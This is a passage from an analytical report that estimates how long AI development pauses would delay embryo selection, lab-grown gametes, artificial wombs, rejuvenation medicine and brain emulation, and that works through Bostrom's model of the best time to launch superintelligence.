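Older estimates are similar. Gwern's *Embryo selection* calculated that the best score available in 2016 would gain about 3 points from ten embryos, and put the upper limit at 9. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, says even an ideal score of this kind could gain at most 6 points. Most of the gap between 6 and 7.3 comes from a correction for measurement error. The developers of the new score tested it against a 13-question quiz, which measures ability badly, and raised the correlation to allow for that. Without the correction, the correlation is 0.355 and the gain is 5.8 points. The correction is reasonable, since parents care more about ability than quiz results, but it depends on knowing how unreliable the quiz is.

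The developers have also kept their method secret, so nobody outside the company can fully check the score. The score works less well for families without European ancestry. In one American sample, its effect was 66% as large for African Americans as for European Americans, and 59% as large for East Asian Americans, though the East Asian figure comes from only 136 children.

A gain of 5 or 7 IQ points would not be noticeable in a single child. According to the sceptical essay, one person's score changes by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. In *Want a tall, smart child?*, Polyakov (2026) considers the benefits minimal and the risks to patients and children real.

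### Eggs and sperm from body cells

The table shows why companies want more embryos. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory from stem cells or other body cells, is a priority for this reason. The technique could also allow people who have no working eggs or sperm to have children.

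In the usual approach, scientists turn a skin or blood cell into a stem cell, then use chemical signals to push it towards becoming an egg or sperm. Two steps are especially hard. The cell must halve its number of chromosomes without losing or doubling any. It must also erase and rewrite its epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes are active. If the tags are wrong, the embryo may die or the child may fall ill, even if the genes are right.

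In 2016 a Japanese team under Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse cells into eggs entirely in a dish and bred healthy pups from them. In 2023 his group made eggs from the cells of male mice. Only 7 of 630 embryos, about 1%, became pups. The result is useful in mice, but that success rate would be unacceptable in a fertility clinic.

Researchers have not got as far with human cells. In 2024 Mitinori Saitou's group in Kyoto grew huge numbers of the early cells that come before eggs and sperm, but they did not develop into either. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a shortcut. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then prompted the egg to discard half the chromosomes. They made 82 such eggs and fertilised them. About 9% of the embryos survived to the sixth day, and every one had abnormal chromosomes.

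Hayashi predicted in 2025 that viable lab-grown human eggs or sperm were about seven years away. The head of Conception, a Californian company working on eggs, thought clinics might have them within five years at best, while the Oregon team expected to need at least a decade before a trial. Conception has investors to encourage, so its estimate deserves the least weight. Hayashi's estimate covers only making the cells, and doctors would still need years to find out whether the cells produce healthy children.

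### Artificial wombs

Scientists are trying to replace both the early and late stages of pregnancy. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept extremely premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of warm fluid. The lambs' lungs were about as developed as those of a human fetus at 23 weeks. Tubes joined each lamb's umbilical cord to a device that added oxygen to its blood, and the lamb's own heart pumped the blood through it. FDA advisers met in 2023 to discuss what evidence a first trial in babies would need.

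This method cannot simply start earlier in pregnancy, because a younger fetus's blood vessels are too small for the tubes and its heart is too weak to push blood through the device. Alan Flake, who led the lamb experiments, said at the time that no technology on the horizon could replace the mother in early pregnancy.

At the other end, a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported in 2021 that they had grown mouse embryos in rotating bottles from about day 5 to day 11 of a roughly 20-day pregnancy. The embryos formed beating hearts and the beginnings of limbs, then died when they grew too large to absorb enough oxygen from the fluid around them. To survive longer they needed a placenta, which brings in food and oxygen, removes waste and makes hormones, and nobody has built an artificial one.

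For humans, the gap runs from about the second week of pregnancy to the twenty-second. In countries with a 14-day limit on embryo research, scientists could not legally test a complete artificial womb on human embryos past that point, even if they had one.

### The delay to each technology

A superintelligence could probably find better epigenetic methods or design a placenta much faster than humans could. But a pregnancy would still take nine months, and tracking a child's health to age five would take another five years. Some harms might show only in middle age, or in the next generation. Mice can have young at two months old, which makes early tests quick, but monkeys take several years to mature.

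The table uses the same assumptions about research as the gene editing estimates, so each year of research that humans complete during a pause adds 0.72 years to the delay. Superintelligence cannot shorten the waiting, which here includes pregnancies, follow-up and, for better scores, collecting test results from more people. Delays are in years.

| Goal | Human-pace date | Research + waiting left in 2030 | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
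|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate embryo scores | 2035 | 2 + 3 years | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Artificial womb for very premature babies | 2035 | 1 + 4 years | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Laboratory-made human eggs or sperm | 2045 | 8 + 7 years | 1.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | 2055 | 15 + 10 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Complete artificial womb | 2075 | 30 + 15 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 21.6 |

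The dates are judgements. The date for laboratory-made eggs is Hayashi's forecast plus a few years, because such forecasts are usually optimistic, and then more time for animal tests, the first pregnancies and some years of follow-up. The date for a complete artificial womb is little better than a guess. The proposals below depend on repeated selection, which combines laboratory-made eggs and sperm with polygenic scores.

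If expert-level AI doubled the pace of research during the pause, a 10-year pause would delay laboratory-made eggs by 1.8 years instead of 5.8. A strict treaty would do little direct harm, because polygenic scores are calculated with ordinary statistics and take far less computation than either draft treaty restricts. As with embryo editing, the law in some places matters more than a pause. Britain forbids fertility clinics to use laboratory-made eggs or sperm, and if that ban were permanent, a pause would delay nothing there.

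### Smarter people as the purpose of a pause

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development, and in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest raising human intelligence before resuming it. They think the alignment problem is solvable, but that people today cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. An alchemist's mistake harmed few people, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect one failed attempt at superintelligence to kill everyone.

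Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own errors before acting on them. They would trust such people's motives more than an AI's, because these people would have ordinary human brains and emotions. That is also why they prefer this plan to Plan A, which asks AI to solve alignment. They think an AI clever enough to help would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer.

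They give no dates, but write that a large number of enhanced researchers would need "a significant number of years or decades", and that the plan cannot work in a race against AI companies. They consider the outcome very uncertain and want governments to explore other routes too.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has worked out the proposal in much more detail. According to Mother Jones (2026), he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to argue for editing embryos, and some of the billionaires who funded the AI boom are also interested. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, his goal is to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 780 billion would reach that level naturally, and perhaps 120 billion people have ever lived.

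Choosing among a few embryos would achieve far less than this. Benson-Tilsen's preferred methods include editing, choosing single chromosomes, and repeated selection, in which scientists would make eggs and sperm from stem cells, combine those with the best scores, turn the result back into stem cells and start again. Several generations would pass in a dish before anyone was born. He estimates that this could raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. The scores explain a little over a ninth of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about a third, the square root of a ninth. He therefore expects IQ to rise by a third as many standard deviations as the score, which is 3.3 standard deviations or 50 points.

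That would still leave the average child well short of seven. With average parents, about 50 in every million such children would reach seven, if ability still followed a bell curve that far from the average. The plan therefore requires either a great many children or exceptional parents.

Benson-Tilsen accepts in his *FAQ* that the method would be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived within 15 years. He uses the term for AI that could improve itself and soon take over the world, which is close to superintelligence as defined here. But he doubts that anyone can be confident AGI will arrive that soon, and Mother Jones reports that he puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 20%.

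His main argument is that it is worth speeding up a way to prevent extinction even if it is decades away. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives and destroys humanity. If smarter people could prevent this after 40 years instead of 50, the chance of extinction would fall by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, it would still fall by about 1 percentage point. He adds that getting to that point a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer.

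He would prefer to enhance adults if he knew how. But nobody has a large dataset on what makes an adult brain more intelligent, and each experiment could take months or years. He expects the work to take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he thinks editing adult brains could add at most two or three standard deviations of intelligence.

### What smarter people would do to the cost of waiting

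Human intelligence amplification (HIA) could also reduce the benefits lost during a pause. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that people want AGI largely because it promises cures, energy and wealth. If millions of geniuses were already supplying these, fewer people would want to gamble on AGI.

In the central case, a 50-year pause delayed the molecular factory by 36 years. If a generation of exceptional scientists and engineers doubled the overall pace of work from 2060, a rough estimate is that humans would finish the factory in 2073, and the delay would fall to about 27 years. Fusion and most gene editing would not arrive any sooner, because humans should have finished them by 2060.

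### How long the pause would have to be

A child conceived in 2035 would be 25 in about 2060. With a 2-year pause, superintelligence would arrive before the child's conception. With a 10-year pause, the child would be about four when it arrived. Only the 50-year pause, which ends in 2080, would leave time for a career, with about twenty years of adult work.

Parents in 2035, however, will probably have only ordinary embryo selection. With ten embryos and the usual losses, it would raise average IQ by about 5 points. A small shift in the average greatly increases the number of very high scores. About 135 of every 100,000 people have an IQ above 145 without selection, and about 400 would with it. That would be a real gain for science, but few of these people would be more capable than the best researchers alive now, who have not solved alignment.

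The stronger methods come later. By the table's dates, scientists would finish the research on repeated selection in 2045. If many parents used it immediately, the oldest children would reach 25 around 2071, nine years before the pause ended. If doctors first followed a small group of children until 2055, as they should, the first children from widespread use would turn 25 around 2080, just as the pause ended. Giving them twenty years to work on alignment would require a pause of about 70 years, until 2100. Expert-level AI could shorten the research, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban such AI too.

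In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen himself raises the objection that some of the people a pause was meant to produce would choose to work on AI, so the pause would have to restrain them too. He assumes that anyone could use the technology, because limiting it to people of good character would be impractical and wrong. Extra intelligence would speed up theory the most, and a theorist with a new idea and a home computer is harder for inspectors to find than a large data centre. Extra intelligence might speed up regulation less, because regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation.

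His reply is that brighter people would also be quicker to see the danger. He argues that since making humanity less intelligent surely would not reduce the risk, making it more intelligent probably would. This conclusion is hasty. Many clever people have heard the warnings and still build AI, and he concedes that intelligence does not stop people from deceiving themselves. Whether the plan helps depends on how many of the new geniuses would work on each side, and nobody can estimate that for people who do not yet exist.

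The scores may not support the plan either. Scientists fit them to people in the normal range, and a child whose score was ten standard deviations above average would be unlike anyone in the data. As with the disease variants, many of the variants in a score don't affect the trait themselves but lie near ones that do. Each round of laboratory selection would separate some of these pairs and make the score less accurate. Nobody knows what side effects such an extreme set of genes would have. IQ tests cannot measure ability at that level, and they don't measure wisdom or judgement at all. Benson-Tilsen hopes that among enough children, some would have those qualities by chance.

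The ethical objections are serious even if the science works. The children could not consent to the experiment and would grow up knowing that others expected them to save the world. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) rules out nonmedical trait selection and places it outside reproductive medicine. Rich parents would probably get the technology first, and polygenic scores that work best for Europeans would widen the gap further. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that a small enhanced team in charge of superintelligence might seize power. They think slow enhancement and well-designed institutions could prevent this, but do not describe the institutions.

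Some people who work on enhancement would not rely on it to solve alignment. A commenter in a discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, whose company develops ways to make many gene edits at once, wrote that the most likely way to solve alignment was still for smart people to work on it now.

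## How long would rejuvenation medicine and brain emulation be delayed?

Rejuvenation medicine would make old bodies work like younger ones. Brain emulation would run a working copy of a brain on a computer. Claims that a pause would do great harm often depend on these two technologies, because either might let people live far longer. Nobody has shown that either could arrive on a given schedule, with or without a superintelligence. The central estimates are that a 10-year pause would delay each by about seven years, and that a 50-year pause would delay rejuvenation by about 24 years and human brain emulation by about 33.

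### What rejuvenation would have to repair

From about the age of 30, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. It would have to cut the risk about thirteenfold to add thirty years. Curing every cancer would add only around three years, because most of the people it saved would soon face heart disease, dementia or infection. Researchers who want to extend life much further therefore try to treat ageing itself.

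In 2023 the biologist Carlos López-Otín and colleagues listed twelve kinds of damage involved in ageing, including DNA mutations, misfolded proteins, exhausted stem cells and chronic inflammation. If these arise separately, doctors may need a different treatment for each. David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist, thinks much of the damage occurs because cells gradually lose their epigenetic marks. If he is right, restoring the marks could repair many kinds of damage at once, though it would not correct mutations or bring back dead nerve cells.

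### Reprogrammed cells, senolytics and an old drug

In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes could turn an adult cell into something like a stem cell. Doing that inside a patient would be disastrous, because the cells would lose their specialised functions and might form tumours. Partial reprogramming switches on some of the genes for a limited time, in the hope of making cells younger without changing their type.

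*World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that the first person received such a treatment in 2026. Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, announced the treatment in June. A virus carries three of Yamanaka's genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain, and the genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that the company left out the fourth gene because of its strong link to cancer. In 2020, Sinclair's laboratory used the same three genes to reverse vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

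The trial mainly tests safety, and NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026) says that fewer than 20 patients will take part. The eye is a sensible place to start, since a failure there is unlikely to kill anyone. Matt Kaeberlein, who runs a preventive medicine company, told Ledford that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high". Life Biosciences says it is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now. That would require delivering the genes to many organs, and delivery is already the main obstacle to gene editing outside the liver.

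Senolytic drugs kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay alive and inflame the tissue around them. Old mice that receive these drugs live longer, but results in people have been disappointing. In 2020, a drug from Unity Biotechnology relieved pain from knee arthritis no better than a placebo. In 2024, another senolytic treatment did not reduce bone breakdown in a trial of 60 older women. Rapamycin, which transplant patients have taken for decades, lengthened the lives of mice by about 9–14% even when treatment began in late middle age. No trial has shown that it lengthens human lives.

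### Waiting for people to die

The most convincing test of a treatment for ageing is whether it reduces deaths, which takes a long time to measure. Suppose a trial enrols 70-year-olds whose yearly risk of dying starts at 2% and doubles every eight years, and gives half of them the treatment and half a placebo. The table gives a rough calculation of how many volunteers the trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

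| What the treatment does | Length of trial | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes people ten years younger at once | 1 year | 3,000 |
| Stops ageing completely | 5 years | 6,000 |
| Slows ageing by a fifth | 5 years | 130,000 |
| Slows ageing by a fifth | 10 years | 13,000 |

In a trial, a drug that slows ageing makes little difference at first, because the treated and untreated groups start out equally old. True rejuvenation would show an effect much sooner, which supports the optimists' case. But a one-year trial would miss cancers that take longer to appear, and cancer is the main fear about reprogramming.

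A good biomarker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome itself, would shorten trials. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on their DNA. Nobody has shown that treatments that lower a clock's reading also lengthen life. Researchers would have to follow treated people until enough of them died, so even a superintelligence would have to wait for at least one such trial.

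Regulators also approve drugs for particular diseases, not for ageing. The planned TAME trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, is meant to get round both problems by counting heart attacks, cancers and dementia as well as deaths. It would still follow 3,000 people for about six years, and its organisers have spent years trying to fund it.

### Escape velocity or a slow climb

Optimists often talk of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. Ray Kurzweil expects the most diligent people to reach it around 2030. In 2021, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey put the chance of reaching it by 2036 at 50%. Amodei suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* that people might live to about 150 if powerful AI compresses a century of biology into a decade.

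Demographers expect far less. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived people. Life expectancy in these places rose by an average of six and a half years between 1990 and 2019, and the gains were slowing. Olshansky's team thinks it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100 this century, unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

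That exception means the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The demographers' figures are good evidence about treating one disease at a time, which is nearly all that medicine has done, but they provide little evidence about a treatment that nobody has invented. The optimists' dates depend on such a treatment, and the earliest dates are hard to believe. Lonvo-z, a gene-editing drug for a single disease, was developed unusually quickly and still needed more than five years of trials. The first reprogramming patient was treated in one eye in 2026, so a whole-body version by 2030 is very unlikely.

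### The delay to rejuvenation

Rejuvenation here means that doctors can give 70-year-olds the health and death rate of 60-year-olds. The central date for achieving this at human pace, 2075, is a guess between the optimists' dates and never. The table gives delays in years and makes the same assumptions about research and trials as the gene editing table.

| Case | Human-pace date | Research + trials left in 2030 | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
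|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that slows ageing slightly | 2050 | 8 + 12 years | 1.4 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Rejuvenation, central case | 2075 | 30 + 15 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Rejuvenation, mostly trials | 2075 | 15 + 30 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Rejuvenation, much harder | 2130 | 80 + 20 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 36.0 |
| Only a superintelligence could do it | Never | | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Nobody could ever do it | Never | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

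In the central case, rejuvenation would arrive around 2051 without a pause. If expert-level AI doubled the pace of research during the pause but did not speed up trials, the delay would fall to 4.4 years for a 10-year pause and 9.3 years for a 50-year pause.

If ageing is much harder than the central case assumes, a short pause would still delay the treatment by about the same amount, but the treatment would arrive much later with or without the pause. In the 2130 case, without any pause, it would arrive around 2069, when someone who is 60 today would be 103. Most people who are now old would die before then, even if superintelligence arrived in 2030.

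Ageing might also be hard for a superintelligence. If it did the same hundred years of work only one and a half times as fast as humans, a 10-year pause would delay rejuvenation by 3.3 years and a 50-year pause by about 17. The argument that a long pause would delay rejuvenation by decades therefore assumes that ageing is hard for humans but fairly easy for a superintelligence. That could be true, but the trials so far are no evidence that a superintelligence would find it easy.

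### How to copy a brain

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that behaves like a brain because the same causes operate inside it. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

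Emulating an animal's brain takes three steps:

1. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, with electrodes or with proteins that glow when a neuron is active.
2. After killing the animal, they fix its brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. An axon (the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals) can cross 50,000 images in a single millimetre.
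3. Programmers build a model with the same neurons and connections, adjust it until it matches the recordings, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

A map of all the connections is called a connectome. Scientists have complete ones only for very small brains.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, first in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, 2024 |
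| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

Even the last two maps are unfinished. When the map of the human sample was released, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its connections. Forty years after the first worm connectome, models of the worm can crawl and navigate in simple ways, but none reproduces everything it does. One reason is that worm neurons also signal through chemicals that bypass the mapped connections. Results for the fruit fly are more encouraging. A model built from its connectome, with only one adjustable parameter, made 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, and 91% were correct. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than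 a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In one simulation, 14,012 graphics chips ran 86 billion simplified neurons at least 65 times slower than real time. But the simulation used connections estimated from ordinary brain scans, so it did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

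### From $16,500 a neuron to a whole human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. For a mouse, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Imaging would take twenty microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

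Proofreading may soon become much cheaper. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation, is developing protein labels that identify each neuron, so that software can match a neuron's pieces without following every twist. PATHFINDER, a recent AI system, reportedly makes proofreaders 84 times as productive. If that held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about $80–250 million, no more than the imaging. The result comes from a preprint and was obtained on high-quality images, so the saving in practice could be smaller.

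A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's and 1,200 times as many neurons. Scaling up the Wellcome figures gives $480–720 billion for imaging and $9–26 trillion for proofreading. With PATHFINDER's gain, proofreading would fall to $100–300 billion, and the whole map would cost between $600 billion and $1 trillion. Finishing the imaging in ten years would take about 19,000 of today's fastest electron microscopes. Cheaper methods could lower these figures a great deal, such as swelling the tissue in a gel until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

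Dates are harder to estimate than costs. Scientists took 38 years to go from mapping 300 neurons to mapping 140,000. At the same rate of growth, they would map a mouse brain around 2062 and a human brain around 2106. Two data points are too few for a reliable trend, and AI should speed up the tracing, but emulation could take longer because it needs more than a map.

### The delay to emulation

Tracing neurons and building models can mostly be sped up, but the physical work is harder to shorten. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that preparing the tissue takes at least several weeks, however much automation is available, and that scanning time depends on the number of microscopes. So money and robots could shorten scanning much more than they could shorten a study of ageing.

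The biggest uncertainty in brain emulation is whether researchers need to copy only the connections between neurons, or also the proteins at each connection, the supporting cells and the hormones. They can find out by experimenting on worms, fish and flies. They cannot record every neuron in a living human brain, so they would have to work out how human neurons behave from their structure alone. A superintelligence might learn to do this quickly, but it would still need data from real animals.

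The table is based on the same assumptions as the rejuvenation table, except that building, recording and scanning replace trials. The dates are judgements, and they are a little earlier than the trend in brain maps suggests.

| Goal | Human-pace date | Research + physical work left in 2030 | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse emulation | 2055 | 15 + 10 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
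| Human emulation, early case | 2070 | 25 + 15 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 20.7 |
| Human emulation, central case | 2100 | 45 + 25 years | 1.4 | 7.2 | 33.3 |
| Human emulation, if only a superintelligence could do it | Never | | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

If robots also made the physical work ten times as fast, human emulation would arrive around 2045 without a pause, rather than 2063. The delay from a 50-year pause would grow only from 33 years to 37, because the same robots would finish the remaining work quickly once the pause ended.

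A strict treaty could directly restrict brain emulation. A mouse emulation would need one to two terabytes of memory, as much as 13 to 25 H100 chips hold, and both draft treaties require monitoring above 16 chips. A human emulation would need well over 10,000 chips. Governments might also ban human emulations during a pause, since thousands of fast copies of a brilliant researcher could be as hard to control as an AI. In the early case, a ban that lasted until 2080 would raise the longest delay from about 21 years to 31.

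Emulation might be most useful during a pause. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that purpose-built AI will probably always do intellectual work better than emulations, so emulations could matter for safety mainly if a worldwide moratorium gave them time to mature. It also argues that such a moratorium is unlikely and that investing in emulation now is probably not worth the money.

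People who died during the wait might still be emulated later if their brains were preserved. Chemically fixed tissue keeps for a long time, so scientists could in principle scan a brain in 2100 that was preserved in 2040. But nobody knows whether today's methods preserve everything an emulation would need, or whether the emulation would be the same person.

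## What is the delay worth in lives and welfare?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. On the central estimate, a 10-year pause would delay rejuvenation medicine by about seven years. At today's rate, about 450 million people would die in that time. The figure is about 90 million for a 2-year pause and 1.5 billion for a 50-year pause. No treatment would prevent all of these deaths or reach everyone at once, but the yearly number will grow as the world's population ages.

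These losses are far larger than those from delayed energy technology. The three-year delay to fusion cost about $93 billion. If each death counted as a loss of only $100,000, three years of deaths would cost about $18.6 trillion, 200 times as much. The value of the delay therefore depends mainly on how many deaths superintelligence could prevent and how many it might cause. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of catastrophe risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

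### Where the 97% threshold comes from

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is one detailed attempt to weigh these deaths against each other. Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong, because a person who refuses to play is safe, while everyone alive today will die if medicine stays as it is. He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.

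Bostrom assumes people have an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average and die mostly from accidents and violence.

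Suppose the only options are launching now and never launching, and a failed launch kills everyone immediately. If x is the catastrophe risk, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If life after a successful launch is q times as good as life now, the threshold rises further, to 1 − 40/(q × new life expectancy). Bostrom calculates the threshold for life expectancies of 1,400 years and 60 years, the second only 20 years more than the current 40. The other two rows in the table use the same formula.

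| Average remaining life after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 50 years | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 40 years (no gain) | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The 50-year row corresponds to the modest rejuvenation described earlier, a gain of about ten years. Reaching 1,400 years would take repeated and much better treatments, so the 97% figure depends on medicine far beyond anything with an estimated date.

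It also addresses whether launching superintelligence is better than never launching it, which few people are asking. A launch with a 90% risk may be better for existing people than no launch ever, but still much worse than a launch ten years later with a 5% risk.

### How fast must the risk fall?

Waiting makes sense if safety research is lowering the catastrophe risk quickly enough. Suppose there are 1,000 people and the risk is 20%. In Bostrom's model, an average remaining life of 40 years means a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, so 25 people die during a year of waiting. Five of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. The other 20 lose 1,400 years each. To make up for that, the year of safety research has to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, which would save about 20 people in 1,000.

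The exact figure is slightly lower, because people also get to live through the year of waiting. Let P be the catastrophe risk, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Waiting pays as long as P falls each year by more than:

m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

With Bostrom's values, m₀ is 0.025 and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. At a risk of 20%, the break-even fall is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or 1.9 percentage points a year.

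The same rule follows from the mathematics in Bostrom's Appendix A. He assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, so that P shrinks at a continuous rate r from its starting value p₀. If the launch happens after t years, the average number of years people have left is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share still alive by the chance of success and by 1,400 years. E is highest when its slope is zero, which happens when r × P = m₀(1 − P) − m₁. Since r × P is the speed at which the risk is falling, this is the break-even rule. Solving for the date gives Bostrom's own formula for the best launch time:

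t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk initially falls at 2.1 percentage points a year, barely more than the 1.9 needed to justify waiting. The best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months, after which the risk is 18.6% and further delay would do more harm than good. If safety work removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls by 0.2 points a year and the best choice is to launch immediately.

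Very fast progress in reducing risk also makes the best wait short, because the work is soon done. If the remaining risk halved every year, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% would be 2.6 years. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and falls slowly.

### The death rate today is much lower than 2.5%

A 2.5% annual death rate would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The actual number is 62 million, or about 0.76% of the world's population. Using 0.76% in the rule, with the risk still at 20%, lowers the break-even fall in risk from 1.9 percentage points a year to about 0.5.

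Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes for simplicity that people are equally likely to die in every year, but most of the world is young or middle-aged and most of its deaths are decades away. His rate puts too many deaths in the first few years, so 0.76% is the better figure for a delay of a year or two.

The annual death rate to use is higher for a longer delay, because the person-affecting view covers the people alive now, who grow older, and leaves out most of the children born later. In a rough calculation using present death rates at each age, about 1.2% of the survivors die each year by the middle of the second decade, and about 1.6% by the middle of the third.

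This changes some of the answers a great deal. In the example where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years if the death rate stays at 0.76%, or to about eight years if it rises as people age. If the risk falls by a hundredth each year, launching immediately is still best. The large changes in some answers illustrate why Bostrom warns readers not to fix on the exact numbers.

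The rule also works for a single person. In the earlier trial example, the death rate was 2% a year at age 70 and 8% at 86. At a catastrophe risk of 20%, the 70-year-old should want to wait only if that risk is falling by more than 1.5 points a year. For the 86-year-old, the figure is 6.3 points. A 30-year-old, with a yearly risk of death of about 0.06%, would gain from waiting another year even if the catastrophe risk did not fall.

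Bostrom accepts this conflict of interests. He argues that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner. He rejects the objection that people who have lived seventy years have had a full life and that the young have the stronger claim, partly because old people themselves value more time. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

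### Discounting, better lives and caution

Few people value a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. Bostrom allows for this with a moderate discount, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before. Ordinary life is then worth about 18 discounted years instead of 40, and life after a successful launch is worth about 33 instead of 1,400. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%, which removes most of the case for accepting enormous risks.

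Bostrom then supposes that life after a launch would be twice as good, which raises the threshold again to 72%. Finally, he allows for risk aversion, since many people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, so that twice as much life is only 1.67 times as valuable.

The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on LessWrong. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it. The percentages in the headings are the starting risk and the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

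| Assumptions | 20%, falling by 10% | 50%, falling by 1% | 50%, falling by 10% | 80%, falling by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | Launch now | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Caution about risk | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

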